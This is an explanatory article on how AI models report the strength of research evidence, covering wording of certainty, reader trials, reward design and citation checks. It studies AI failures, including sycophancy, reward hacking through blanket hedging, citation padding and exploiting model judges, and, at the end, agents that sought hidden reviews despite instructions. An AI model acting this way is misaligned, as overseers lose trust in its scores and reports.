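| Moderate | X probably results in a large reduction | X probably reduces the outcome slightly | X probably results in little to no difference |
| Low | X may result in a large reduction | X may reduce the outcome slightly | X may result in little to no difference |
| Very low | The evidence is very uncertain | The evidence is very uncertain | The evidence is very uncertain |

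For an effect of moderate size, the writer uses the plain verb, as in "vitamin D probably reduces falls". In the survey, 84 of the 85 people who answered the question agreed that a conclusion should reflect both size and certainty, but they disagreed about particular words. Half rejected "appears" for low-certainty evidence, some because it sounded supernatural. Santesso and colleagues dropped it but kept "may", although some respondents pointed out that readers could take it to mean "may or may not".

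The writer describes the size of the effect from the best estimate alone, because the certainty rating already reflects the width of the confidence interval. Suppose a treatment raises quality of life by 0.3 points on a ten-point scale, with an interval from −1.8 to 2.3, and the smallest change patients would notice is one point. If the certainty is low, under this scheme the writer says the treatment "may have little to no effect".

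That wording is risky because the interval includes both noticeable benefit and noticeable harm. A hurried reader could conclude that researchers had shown that the treatment doesn't work. Language models also tend to confuse an uncertain effect with no difference, as the MedEvidence tests showed, so an assistant should add that the studies can't rule out an important effect.

The choice of statistical model can also change the wording. If the smallest worthwhile gain in reading is 0.10, the fixed-effect average of 0.07 leads to "may make little to no difference" and the random-effects average of 0.16 leads to "may improve reading slightly". The weighed reply included both phrases for this reason. Santesso and colleagues advise writers not to apply the scheme automatically.

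### Whether readers understand the wording

Most of the people who approved these phrases were experts in research methods. Holst, Woloshin and colleagues tested similar wording on the public in *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* (2025). They ran two randomized trials in 2023 and analysed answers from 543 Americans and 452 Norwegians who did not regularly wear glasses. Each person read a summary of a real study of whether wearing glasses lowers the risk of catching COVID-19. The summaries described the certainty of the evidence in GRADE wording, in everyday wording or not at all, and half of them also gave a margin of error.

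The researchers then asked how sure one can be about the effect. The correct answer was "mixed but more unsure than sure". Among people who did not see a margin of error, these shares chose it:

| Description of certainty | United States | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9% | 42.5% |
| GRADE wording | 32.9% | 42.3% |
| Everyday wording | 37.4% | 52.6% |

When Holst and colleagues combined the two trials, they found that everyday wording helped (odds ratio 1.82, interval 1.16 to 2.88). The effect of GRADE wording was unclear. The trials don't establish that everyday wording is better than GRADE wording, since each group had only 71 to 101 people and the two versions did almost equally well in the United States. Even with the best version, many readers misjudged the certainty.

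Showing the margin of error had mixed effects. About 27% of the people who saw it understood the range of possible effects, compared with 2% of those who did not. But when Holst and colleagues added it to the everyday wording, the share who judged the overall certainty correctly fell from 37% to 28% in the United States and from 53% to 37% in Norway, and more people thought the evidence was very uncertain. An assistant could instead describe the range in words, such as "anything from a small benefit to a small harm", though these trials did not test that.

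Admitting uncertainty can also reduce readers' trust in the writer somewhat. In Norway, people who read about the certainty of the evidence rated the summary less trustworthy if it also gave a margin of error. Most other ratings of the summaries changed little. Holst and colleagues also cite two earlier trials in which people tended to assume that evidence was good unless told otherwise. When told its quality was low, they trusted the information less and were less likely to adopt the treatment.

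Readers should have less confidence in a weak finding, so part of this loss is appropriate. Among Americans who read nothing about uncertainty, 36% said they would probably wear or recommend glasses during a surge of infections. The share was about 21 points lower among those who read about both the certainty and the margin of error. The Norwegian result is harder to justify, because people were rating whether the summary was a trustworthy account of what is known, and they rated the more complete summary lower. In both trials, readers knew a university or public health institute was behind the research, so reactions to an AI assistant could differ.

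### Five kinds of conflict

When sources disagree, the best form of reply depends on the reason. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, sort the relationships among search results into five kinds:

| Relationship among the sources | Example | Reply it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | When did the Titanic set sail? | Answer directly, without adding doubt |
| Complementary information | Is public transport faster than driving in cities? | Combine the partial answers, without presenting a debate |
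| Conflicting opinions or research results | Is fasting good for people with diabetes? | Describe the debate and summarise each side neutrally |
| Outdated information | How many countries have recognized same-sex marriage? | Give the newest figure and perhaps mention older ones |
| Misinformation | When did a TV season come out, if one site has the wrong date? | Ignore the wrong source |

Human annotators applied these labels to 458 questions, each with about nine Google results. They found misinformation for only five questions, too few to learn much about that kind. Cattan and colleagues then gave the questions and search results to five models, and also ran one of them with extended reasoning. A model judge checked whether each reply had the right form, and it agreed with people on 89 of 100 examples.

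With an ordinary prompt, the models' replies had the right form 59% to 68% of the time. That rose by an average of nine percentage points when a model first named the kind of conflict, then wrote its reply in a second step. Cattan and colleagues report a gain of 5.5 points for doing both in one step, although their scores for each model average to a gain of 6.8. When the researchers gave the models the correct label, the gain was 24 points. The models could usually write the right form of reply, but they often misidentified the conflict. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose the correct label 65% of the time.

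The improvement was greatest on questions where opinions or research results conflicted. With extended reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash handled 36% of these questions correctly. That rose to 73% when it named the conflict first and 88% when it was given the correct label. When models didn't name the conflict, they often gave only one viewpoint or strongly favoured one. On questions where the sources agreed, naming the conflict lowered the score from 78% to 75%. Newer models may need less help.

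The category that improved most is also the weakest part of the scheme, because it groups opinions with research results. A neutral summary suits the question of whether humans are fundamentally good, but it can mislead when one side of a research dispute has much better evidence. An assistant that gave the early ivermectin trials and the later, larger ones equal weight could pass this test. Zhang, Ma and colleagues used the opposite standard in the biomedical conflict test described earlier, failing any model that listed both sides without reaching a main conclusion.

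Questions of opinion and questions about research results need separate categories. An assistant should answer questions of opinion by describing the main views. For research results, it should say which side the evidence favours and how strongly, then explain the disagreement. Naming the kind of conflict first would still help, because the model then has to check whether the sources disagree at all.

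### The Consensus Meter

Some products display the balance of research as a chart. Consensus, a search tool for academic papers, has a Consensus Meter that sorts papers by whether they answer a question with "yes", "possibly", "mixed" or "no" and shows the percentage in each group. The librarian Aaron Tay (2025) reviewed the tool in *A 2025 Deep Dive of Consensus* and calls the meter essentially a form of vote counting.

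In *Access to Consensus Pro via SMU Libraries* (2025), Tay asked whether chess training improves children's academic performance. The meter covered 17 papers:

| Answer | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 7 | 41% |
| Possibly | 2 | 12% |
| Mixed | 4 | 24% |
| No | 4 | 24% |

The most common answer was "yes", but none of the seven papers supporting it was a randomized trial, systematic review or meta-analysis. Papers of those types tended to be more negative. Tay concluded that the evidence as a whole pointed to no causal effect.

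Consensus takes some account of quality when it searches. It ranks papers partly by citations, date and journal reputation, and its deepest search keeps at most 50 papers. These signals influence which papers are counted, but each counted paper then has equal weight. The signals are also crude. Tay notes that an old positive study often has more citations than the newer paper that refuted it.

The 41% is only a share of the papers that the search selected, and a different search might change it, but a reader could easily take it as the probability that chess helps. The meter also doesn't show the size of effects. It classified 16 of 17 papers as "yes" on whether personality traits influence career success, but a trait that barely matters and one that transforms a career would both count as "yes". A systematic review counts as one paper, and each trial it includes can count as another, so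 the same evidence may be counted several times.

Consensus does show the number of high-tier studies for each answer, which is how Tay noticed the pattern in the chess results. He considers the meter a useful way to start exploring a topic. The meter would be less misleading if Consensus charted the stronger study designs separately, or showed a pooled effect with its interval when the studies were similar enough to combine.

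### False balance and false certainty

False balance means presenting two positions as equally well supported when the evidence strongly favours one. For example, an assistant could say that some trials of ivermectin found fewer COVID deaths and others found no difference. This is accurate but would leave the user thinking that the two sets of trials were equally good. False certainty means stating a conclusion more firmly than the evidence allows. An assistant would have made this mistake in early 2021 if it had said that ivermectin cuts deaths by 75%.

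An audit in *BMJ Open* checked chatbot answers for false balance and also found that they were worded with a great deal of confidence. In February 2025, researchers put 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance to the publicly available versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Meta AI. Two experts on each topic rated the answers, counting one as problematic if it could plausibly lead a layperson to an ineffective treatment or to harm. Of the 250 answers, 49.6% were problematic, including 19.6% that were highly problematic, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*.

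The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition and athletic performance. Open-ended questions produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic* adds that the chatbots answered confidently, with few caveats, and refused to answer only twice. Their references were on average only 40% complete, and no chatbot produced a fully accurate list. Most users would not have noticed these flaws, since few people open the sources behind an AI answer.

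The researchers designed the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, so the 49.6% is not an error rate for ordinary use. That figure also combines several kinds of fault, so it does not measure how common false balance is. The models are now almost two years old. The researchers attributed the faults partly to chatbots not looking up current information by default, but assistants now often search before they answer.

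Developers could overcorrect by making an assistant hedge everything. Human reviewers often don't state a conclusion. *Conclusiveness, linguistic characteristics and readability of Cochrane plain language summaries* examined 4,360 Cochrane summaries written for the public between 1995 and 2019, and 80% had no conclusive message. In many cases the evidence was probably too weak to support one. But a user who reads only that the evidence is inconclusive doesn't learn which way it leans. If the studies support it, "may reduce pain slightly" is just as honest and more useful.

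### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, lists rules such as "Assume an objective point of view", "Don't be sycophantic" and "Express uncertainty". On an empirical question, an assistant can follow all three by weighing the evidence, stating how certain it is and not changing its conclusion to please the user.

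In that version, objectivity and the ban on sycophancy had user-level authority, while expressing uncertainty was only a guideline. In September 2025, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* ranked guidelines lowest, below instructions from users and from developers who build products on the model. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company wants models to follow this chain of command instead of deciding for themselves which instructions to obey. A business that wanted confident answers could therefore presumably tell the model to hedge less.

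In August 2026, OpenAI clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Both changes matter for research questions. Someone who asks why vitamin C prevents colds is assuming that it does, which the trials don't support for most people. An assistant that has read only six abstracts should say its search was brief.

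OpenAI said in March 2026 that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced both unnecessary caveats and overly declarative phrasing, in response to user feedback. These aims are compatible if the model removes only unnecessary caveats. Removing a stock reminder to see a doctor may do no harm, but removing "may" from a low-certainty finding changes its meaning.

A model won't always follow a written rule. *SpecEval* (2025) describes an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, although the Model Spec discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI traced the problem partly to an additional training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Ratings could weaken the rule on uncertainty in the same way. If users trust an answer less when it includes a margin of error, as the Norwegian readers did, a model trained on their ratings may learn to leave the uncertainty out.

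## Training assistants to report the state of the literature

User ratings are one of several scores that developers use in reinforcement learning. In this training, a model writes several replies to the same question, and a person or program gives each one a score, called a reward. The developer then adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely, so the model will learn to weigh evidence only if doing so raises the reward.

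Common training rewards do little to encourage assistants to report the state of the literature. A rater who hasn't read the trials can tell whether a reply is clear and confident, but not whether it relies on the best trials. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) cite earlier research in which alignment training, which often uses human preferences, left models overconfident.

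Developers can also reward citations by checking whether the cited source supports each sentence. The one-study reply about the reading programme would do well on this check, because the 64-pupil trial did find a gain of 0.60. The reply that counted studies would also do well. The check cannot penalise a reply for the trials it leaves out or the weight it gives to the ones it includes.

### Rewarding stronger sources

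One remedy is to teach the model that some documents deserve more trust than others. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) did this in *Not All Contexts Are Equal* with ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. They labelled each document as high, medium or low in credibility and trained models on about 15,000 examples. GPT-3.5 wrote explanations for the example answers, taking the labels into account.

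When both were given the same labels showing which documents to trust, the trained models beat the standard versions on all seven test sets, so the labels alone were not enough. On one set, where at least half the documents were fake news, a trained version of Mistral 7B scored 0.61 out of 1, compared with 0.32 for the standard model.

But the models only had to use labels they were given. In the fake-news test, Pan and colleagues had already marked the fabricated articles as unreliable. The training labels reflected only how well each document matched the question, so they could not teach a model to recognise a weak study.

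Lu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Med-R³*, built the evidence hierarchy into reinforcement learning. They trained models on 10,521 medical questions in three stages:

1. The model earns rewards for correct answers, for reasoning that resembles a stronger model's, and for searching at least three times.
2. The reward for reasoning gives way to one for retrieval, which depends on the level of evidence in the retrieved documents and how much of the reasoning draws on them.
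3. Only correct answers and the right format count.

In the second stage, a language model places each document on one of six levels. A systematic review or meta-analysis gets 6 points, a randomized trial 5, a cohort study 4, a case-control study 3, a case series 2 and expert opinion 1. The quality score is the average over all the documents the model retrieved.

With this training, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 56.0% across eight medical datasets, compared with 50.0% for the better of two general methods of training models to search. Without the quality score, the model averaged 54.2%. Most of the tests were exam or diagnosis questions with one right answer, so the results are weak evidence of how a model handles conflicting trials.

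Averaging also creates a bad incentive. The early meta-analysis of magnesium for heart attacks would score 6 on its own. If the model also found ISIS-4, the much larger trial that contradicted it, the average would fall to 5.5, so the model would lose points for finding the most important study. A better reward would give credit for each relevant study that improves the evidence, based on both the study's design and how well researchers ran it.

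### Rewarding what a good answer contains

A rubric can reward the content of an answer more directly. Developers often ask a language model to write one from the question alone. Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) say in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* that these rubrics mostly check surface qualities such as clarity. They instead have a model research the topic before writing criteria based on what it found. Some criteria name a mistake the answer should avoid, which is useful for questions about evidence because overclaiming is so common.

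In *DEEPRUBRIC*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) gather the evidence before they write the question. A language model starts with a broad topic, splits it into narrower questions and retrieves documents for each. It repeats this for up to three levels, producing an evidence tree. The narrowest questions become the rubric's criteria, and the model combines them into one research question. The rubric therefore covers the question, and documents support each factual criterion.

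A second model checked the results, revising nearly all of them and dropping 7.9%. That left 9,064 questions with an average of seven criteria each. During training, a model judge scores a report from 0 to 4 on each criterion. The weighted average of these scores makes up half the reward, and the rest depends on format, citations and use of the search tools.

The method greatly reduced the processor time needed for training. An eight-billion-parameter model averaged 68.3 on three tests of report writing after about 750 hours, while a similar model, DR Tulu, had reached 68.2 after about 9,700 hours. In a shorter comparison on the same training questions, criteria from the evidence tree gave an average of 67.1, compared with 64.8 for criteria written from the question alone and 63.3 for criteria written after a search.

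Zhu and colleagues also tested the rubrics directly by changing three to five facts, such as names, dates and negations, in each of 750 reports. The original did not score higher than the altered version in 46 cases under the evidence-tree rubrics and in 99 cases under rubrics written from the question. This shows that the evidence-tree criteria are good at catching false facts, but not that they would catch a report that states every fact correctly and relies on the wrong study.

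About 42% of the criteria concern logic, including comparison and synthesis, which is closer to weighing. But these criteria have no supporting documents attached, so the judge has nothing to check them against. Criteria for weighing should state the result that a competent reviewer would reach. For the head teacher's question about the reading programme, they could be:

- The reply gives the average gain across all four trials as small or close to zero, and does not present the 64-pupil trial's result as the gain to expect.
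- The reply says that the small trials found larger gains than the large ones, and offers any explanation for this only as a possibility.
- The reply describes the certainty as low, and does not claim that the trials have shown the programme to work or to fail.

The weighed reply in the previous section meets all three criteria, while the one-study reply and the count meet none, although both would pass a citation check. These criteria take more work to write than factual ones because someone has to combine the trials first. A developer could take the combined result from a published review or calculate it with code.

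Rubrics can also test how the parts of an answer fit together. *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) uses questions that require a chain of facts, such as identifying a person from clues about an employer and a prize. Its method, citation-aware rubric rewards, splits each question into single facts. A reply earns credit for a fact only if it names the people or things involved, the cited pages support the fact, and other supported facts connect it to the final answer.

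A reply with a wrong final answer gets no reward, while a correct one gets 0.7 plus up to 0.3 for the share of facts that pass, measured against the best reply to the same question. This combined reward worked better than rewarding only correct answers, which a model can reach by luck or by ignoring most of the clues. On BrowseComp, a set of hard search questions, the larger of two models scored 20.5% before reinforcement learning, 18.9% after training on correct answers alone, and 24.8% after training on the combined reward. In these tests, the model could read about twice as much text as in training. With the training limit, training on either reward improved the score.

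The connection rule would also help with research questions, since it would deny credit for a meta-analysis that has no bearing on the conclusion. But when trials disagree, they don't form a single chain leading to one answer, as the facts in a puzzle do, so the rubric also has to specify how much each trial should count.

### Rewarding honest probabilities

Another approach is to have the model state how likely a claim is and compare the forecast with what happened. With p for the stated probability, and an outcome of 1 if the claim turns out true and 0 if it turns out false, the reward is

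reward = 1 − (p − outcome)²

This is 1 minus the squared error that the Brier score averages. It is a proper scoring rule, so a model earns the most, on average, by stating its true belief. Suppose the model believes that the claim has a probability q of being true. It then expects a reward of 1 − (1 − p)² with probability q and 1 − p² otherwise:

expected reward = 1 − q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p² = 1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)²

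The model controls only p, so it can change only the last term. That term is a penalty unless p equals q, so the model gets the highest expected reward by reporting what it actually believes. For example, if a model believes a treatment has a 70% chance of working, its expected reward is 0.79 if it says 70%, 0.75 if it says 50% and 0.70 if it claims to be certain the treatment works.

The square is essential because without it the model would learn to exaggerate. If the reward were 1 minus the plain distance between p and the outcome, the same model would average 0.58 for saying 70% and 0.70 for saying 100%.

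### What EDB-Bio and Ibis0 found

In October 2026, Igoe and colleagues applied this idea to biological evidence. They built EDB-Bio, a dataset with 96,000 training episodes and 6,000 test episodes. In each episode, a model receives a hypothesis and up to 16 results from other experiments, then states the probability that the hypothesis is true. The outcome is a real measurement that the researchers held back.

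A third of the hypotheses concern whether a drug raises or lowers the activity of a gene in cancer cells, a third whether cancer cells need a particular gene to grow, and a third whether a genetic variant is linked to a trait. The evidence ranges from closely related experiments, such as tests of the same drug in another type of cell, to irrelevant ones. Some episodes contain plenty of useful evidence and others almost none, so a good forecaster has to be confident in some cases and unsure in others.

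The researchers trained the Ibis0 models from an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. One version learned from the reward above and gives its probability in text. Another, the classifier, learned from cross-entropy, a different proper scoring rule, and outputs only a number.

The table compares them with Qwen3 before training and two leading models from July 2026. Ranking (AUROC) is the chance that a model gives a true hypothesis a higher probability than a false one. The calibration gap is the average difference between the stated probabilities and how often the hypotheses were true.

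| Model | Brier score (lower is better) | Ranking (AUROC) | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0 points |
| Qwen3 before training | 0.334 | 0.661 | 31 points |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.288 | 0.737 | 26 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.752 | 24 points |
| Ibis0, text version | 0.193 | 0.773 | 3 points |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 | 0.820 | 7 points |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol ranked the hypotheses well, but their probabilities were generally too low, and their Brier scores were no better than those of a program that always answers 50%. When Igoe and colleagues rescaled each model's probabilities using known outcomes, their Brier scores fell to 0.200 for Opus 5 and 0.206 for GPT-5.6-Sol, so most of the problem was the scale of the forecasts. The classifier still scored better, at 0.171, after the same adjustment.

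The design of the test partly explains the low probabilities. Half of the hypotheses in EDB-Bio are true, but only about 9% of measurements in the original drug data were significant. A forecast that most drug effects are absent would therefore be accurate for cells in general but not for this test. On genetic links, where the data comes from a catalogue of mostly positive findings, Opus 5 did better than the constant forecast, with a Brier score of 0.202. Telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration modestly but made their rankings worse.

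Igoe and colleagues also measured how far each new result moved a model's forecast, and found that every model overreacted on average. They express this as a slope, where 1 means updates are the right size and lower numbers mean they are too large. The text version of Ibis0 had a slope of 0.89, the classifier 0.41 and one version of untrained Qwen3 0.13. The two leading models fell in between.

Suppose a result justifies doubling the odds of a hypothesis, which raises its probability from 50% to 67%. A model with a slope of 0.41 would multiply the odds by about 5.4 and reach 84%. This is the same mistake as trusting a single striking study too much. Random variation in the text models' answers makes their overreaction look worse than it is, but it can't explain the classifier's overreaction, because the classifier always gives the same answer to the same input. The classifier also had the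 best Brier score, so a developer who checks only the final forecasts could miss the problem.

The training also did not fully carry over to new subjects. When Igoe and colleagues trained the classifier on two of the areas and tested it on the third, it kept 58% to 86% of the improvement in calibration but essentially none of the improvement in telling true hypotheses from false ones. Its Brier scores on the unfamiliar areas were 0.234, 0.254 and 0.299, so it beat the constant forecast in only one.

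Even the calibration result calls for caution, because all three areas had equal numbers of true and false hypotheses. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain why calibration carried over. A model that had learned to centre its forecasts on 50% would look well calibrated on these areas but do badly in a field where one hypothesis in ten is true.

The training and test data also partly overlapped. For 53% of the test episodes on genetic links, the held-back result appeared as evidence in the training data. Removing all overlapping episodes changed the Ibis0 models' average Brier scores by at most 0.005, so the overlap probably did not produce the main result.

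Calibrated forecasts may also help an assistant decide what to read next. In another test, models chose which of 16 hidden results to reveal. Ibis0 did no better than the others when asked to pick directly. But when a program used Ibis0 to calculate which result would reduce its uncertainty most, the first choice gained about 2.5 times as much information as that of the best model that picked directly. A search assistant could use the same calculation to choose which papers to open.

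EDB-Bio is the best evidence so far that training can improve how a model turns results into a probability. It covers only part of the task, because each piece of evidence is a tidy summary of one measurement. Ibis0 never had to detect that researchers had failed to conceal group assignments, or that two papers described the same trial.

### Training on written reasoning

Developers can also train a model on the steps that come before the answer. In *From Evidence to Judgment* (December 2025), Mishra, Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned four open models to write out their reasoning about documents that may conflict. The model first judges whether each document supports an answer, partly supports one or is irrelevant, and notes the document's main fact. It then classifies the conflict as one of the five types from *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*. Finally, it writes an answer with citations, or refuses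 if the evidence is insufficient.

Mishra and colleagues used 943 examples for training and validation and 736 others for testing. The biggest gain was in refusing at the right times, measured by an F1 score that falls if a model refuses too seldom or too often. Untrained models scored at most 0.43, while trained models scored at least 0.82, even when the instructions were cut from 1,965 words to 40. The refusal questions in the two sets came partly from the same earlier collection, so the models may have learned some of its quirks.

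The written reasoning appears to help. The researchers also trained two of the models on nearly the same examples without the reasoning, and these versions did worse on every measure when given the short instructions. The drawback is that replies with reasoning were about ten times as long.

However, the trained models did not consistently reach the right answer more often. On questions with a single correct conclusion, they beat the untrained models in seven of 12 comparisons, about what chance would produce. This may be because the reasoning never includes a judgement of how strong a study is. Its label for source quality comes only from the web address, so a large trial and a small one in the same journal would get the same label. For research questions, each note should record the study's design, size, result and main flaw, along with a trial registration number so that the same trial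 isn't counted twice.

### Where the right answers come from

All of these methods except user ratings need a trusted answer to compare with the model's. Systematic reviews are the most plentiful source. A developer can give the model the original trials, hide the review, and reward conclusions and certainty ratings that match the reviewers', as MedEvidence does for testing. But the model would also learn the reviewers' mistakes. For the device that closes a hole in the heart, the developer would have rewarded the answer "no difference" shortly before new trials found a benefit.

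Replications test a claim against new data instead of expert opinion, and some evidence suggests that training on them helps. In the Center for Open Science's contest, teams' forecasts improved after the organisers released the first round's outcomes, but when the claims moved to health behaviour, about half the teams did worse than a constant 50% forecast. This resembles Ibis0's trouble with unfamiliar areas of biology and suggests that developers need outcomes from every field the assistant will cover, but only hundreds of replications are available so far.

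Whether a finding replicates is also a slightly different question from whether it is true, which is what users want to know. In the earlier example, a finding with a 77% chance of being true had only about a 40% chance of replicating. A model trained on replication outcomes would learn to output 40%, which is far too low an estimate of the chance that the finding is true.

Large later trials are the most convincing source of answers to score a model against. A developer could give a model only the ivermectin studies available in January 2021 and compare its forecast with the results of the large trials that followed. Such cases are few, and researchers don't choose at random which treatments to test again. The model's original training data may also include the outcome, so the fairest cases are trials whose results came out after that training ended.

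EDB-Bio suggests a cheaper option, which is to hide one trial from a meta-analysis and have the model predict its result from the rest. This would supply thousands of examples, but the hidden trials would come from the same published literature as the others. If journals had rejected trials with disappointing results, the model would learn to predict the results that get published.

### How models could game the rewards

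A model learns whatever earns points, including shortcuts the developer did not intend. For an assistant that reports uncertainty, the most obvious shortcut is hedging. If most training questions have weak evidence, the model can satisfy the rubric by writing "certainty is low" every time. The training set therefore also needs questions with strong evidence, and the rubric needs to penalise needless doubt about them.

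A proper scoring rule only mildly discourages hedging. On EDB-Bio, always answering 50% gets an average reward of 0.75, while the text version of Ibis0 received about 0.81. If 90% of the claims in a training set were true, a model could get 0.91 by always answering 90%, without reading any evidence. Balancing true and false claims, as Igoe and colleagues did, removes that shortcut but may teach the model that half of all claims are true. A developer could balance the training set and then adjust the model's probabilities for each field.

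A model can game rewards for source quality in a different way. Under the six-level score in Med-R³, it can earn full marks by finding any meta-analysis, including the ivermectin one that relied on a fraudulent trial. To prevent this, the reward could depend on the reviewers' certainty rating, and a program could check the review and its trials for retractions.

Models can also pad their work. Zhang, Lv and colleagues count at most 20 cited pages per answer, so that a model can't raise its score by citing everything it finds. Lu and colleagues checked whether their reward for searching had led to pointless searches, and judged only about 4.5% to be redundant. That check and most of the rewards in this section rely on model judges, which a model may learn to exploit during training.

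Another gap in probability rewards is that they score only the number. A model could give a well-calibrated 60% and still write that a treatment "clearly works". Few users would notice the mismatch, and many would remember only the words. One solution is to show the reply without the number to a reader, either a person or another model. The reader estimates how likely the claim is to be true, and the developer scores that estimate against the outcome. The assistant would get the highest reward when its wording gave the reader an accurate level of confidence.

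## Checking whether an answer reflects the evidence

Developers need to know whether training an assistant to weigh evidence worked, and users need to know how far to trust its answers. Anyone checking an answer can ask whether its sources exist, whether each source supports the sentence that cites it, and whether the whole answer matches the body of evidence.

An answer can mislead even when all its citations are real and accurate. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) gives an example from o3-deep-research, an OpenAI system that searches the web at length and writes a report. When Jung, Diniz and colleagues asked it about surgery for bleeding in the brain, it wrote that large trials such as STICH and STICH II had found no statistically significant improvement in survival or recovery with early open surgery. Both trials did report that, but a Cochrane review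 concluded that surgery to remove the clot may reduce deaths and may improve recovery. The review also covered other kinds of operation, so it does not prove the system's statement false, but a reader would have come away thinking that surgery doesn't help.

### Does the source exist?

A program can check whether a cited page exists. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the links that ten systems, mostly from 2025, gave in reply to 100 research questions. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the links did not open. Between 3% and 13% of the links also had no record in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so the system had probably invented them. The archive is incomplete, so a few of these may have been real. Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research mode had the highest rates and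 gave the most links, an average of 113 per question.

When Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program for checking links, the share of dead links in their final answers fell below 1%. GPT-5.1's share fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, ran the program but kept proposing links that the program had flagged. Developers would do better to have ordinary code delete dead links than to rely on the model.

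A real paper may also no longer deserve a citation because it has been retracted. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) tested three models without web access on 161 prominent retracted articles. The models incorrectly classified 82% to 88% of the articles as not retracted.

*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score for how far an answer relies on retracted papers:

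retraction score = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning / all citations used as support)

An answer with eight supporting citations, one of them retracted, scores 0.875. That score looks respectable even if the conclusion depends on the retracted paper, so a checker should also test whether the other seven citations support the conclusion.

### Does the source support the sentence?

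*DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) checks whether sources support an answer using two grids, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source. One grid marks the sources that each statement cites. In the other, a model judge marks the sources that actually support each statement. Citation accuracy is the share of citations that appear in both grids. If four of an answer's seven citations are to sources that support the statement, its citation accuracy is 57%. A statement is unsupported if none of the listed sources supports it, whether or not the answer cites them.

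In August 2025, Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to nine systems. Of these questions, 168 came from a website about public debates and 135 from experts in various fields. The table gives the results for the deep research modes and for GPT-5's ordinary search:

| System | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy | One-sided answers to debate questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 12.5% | 79.1% | 54.7% |
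| Gemini deep research | 53.6% | 50.3% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5 search | 58.9% | 31.4% | 69.7% |
| YouChat deep research | 74.6% | 72.3% | 63.1% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% | 94.8% |
| Perplexity deep research | 97.5% | 58.0% | 63.1% |

Some of these figures may be unreliable. Perplexity's reports averaged about six citations, 58% of them accurate, so they should have contained several supported statements. Yet almost none of the statements that counted towards the 97.5% had support. Either most of the accurate citations were attached to statements that the judge considered irrelevant to the question, or one of the measurements is wrong. The researchers also could not read about 15% of the cited pages, some because of paywalls, and statements that relied on those pages probably counted as unsupported. The judge's decisions about support correlated at only 0.62 with human decisions on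 100 test cases. These problems could explain small differences between systems, but the gap between GPT-5 deep research and the others is too large for them to explain.

The one-sidedness measure is a poor substitute for checking the body of evidence. An answer passes if it includes at least one statement on each side, so a falsely balanced answer would pass, and one that correctly reported that all the good evidence points one way could fail.

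### How SciConBench scores a conclusion

Checking an answer against the body of evidence requires knowing what the evidence supports. Jung and colleagues rely on Cochrane reviews for this in their benchmark, SciConBench, which appeared in June 2026 and had grown to 9,214 questions by October. A language model turns each review's stated objective into a question, and the reviewers' conclusions serve as the reference answer. Two medical students judged 92 of 100 questions faithful to the review.

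The system under test searches the web and writes a one-paragraph conclusion. Language models then split both this paragraph and the reference answer into single facts, rewrite each fact so that it makes sense alone, and remove irrelevant or repeated ones. A model judge labels each fact in the system's answer as supported by the review, contradicted by it, or neither. Precision measures how correct the answer is:

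precision = (supported facts / all facts in the answer) × (1 − contradicted facts / all facts in the answer)

Recall measures how complete it is:

recall = reference facts that the answer covers / all reference facts

The overall score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either one is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a review of the reading programme from the earlier examples reached a conclusion with four facts: the programme may improve reading slightly or make little difference, gains were larger in the small trials than in the large ones, certainty is low, and no trial followed pupils beyond a year. An assistant answers:

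> The programme improves reading substantially. A randomized trial with 64 pupils found a gain of 0.60 standard deviations. Larger trials found smaller gains. The programme costs $50 per pupil.

The review contradicts the first sentence, supports the second and third, and does not mention the price. Precision is 2/4 × (1 − 1/4), or 0.375. Of the four reference facts, the answer covers only the difference between small and large trials, so recall is 0.25. F1 is 0.30.

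Deleting the price would raise the score to 0.32, even if the price is correct. Deleting the false first sentence would raise it only to 0.36, although that sentence is the most likely to make a school waste its money. The score weights every fact equally, and it penalises true information that the review leaves out.

### Hiding the reviews

A system that can search the web may find the Cochrane review and copy its conclusion. In Jung's *AI Is Already Giving Medical Conclusions. Are They Any Good?*, the lead researcher describes agents that looked for the reviews despite instructions not to.

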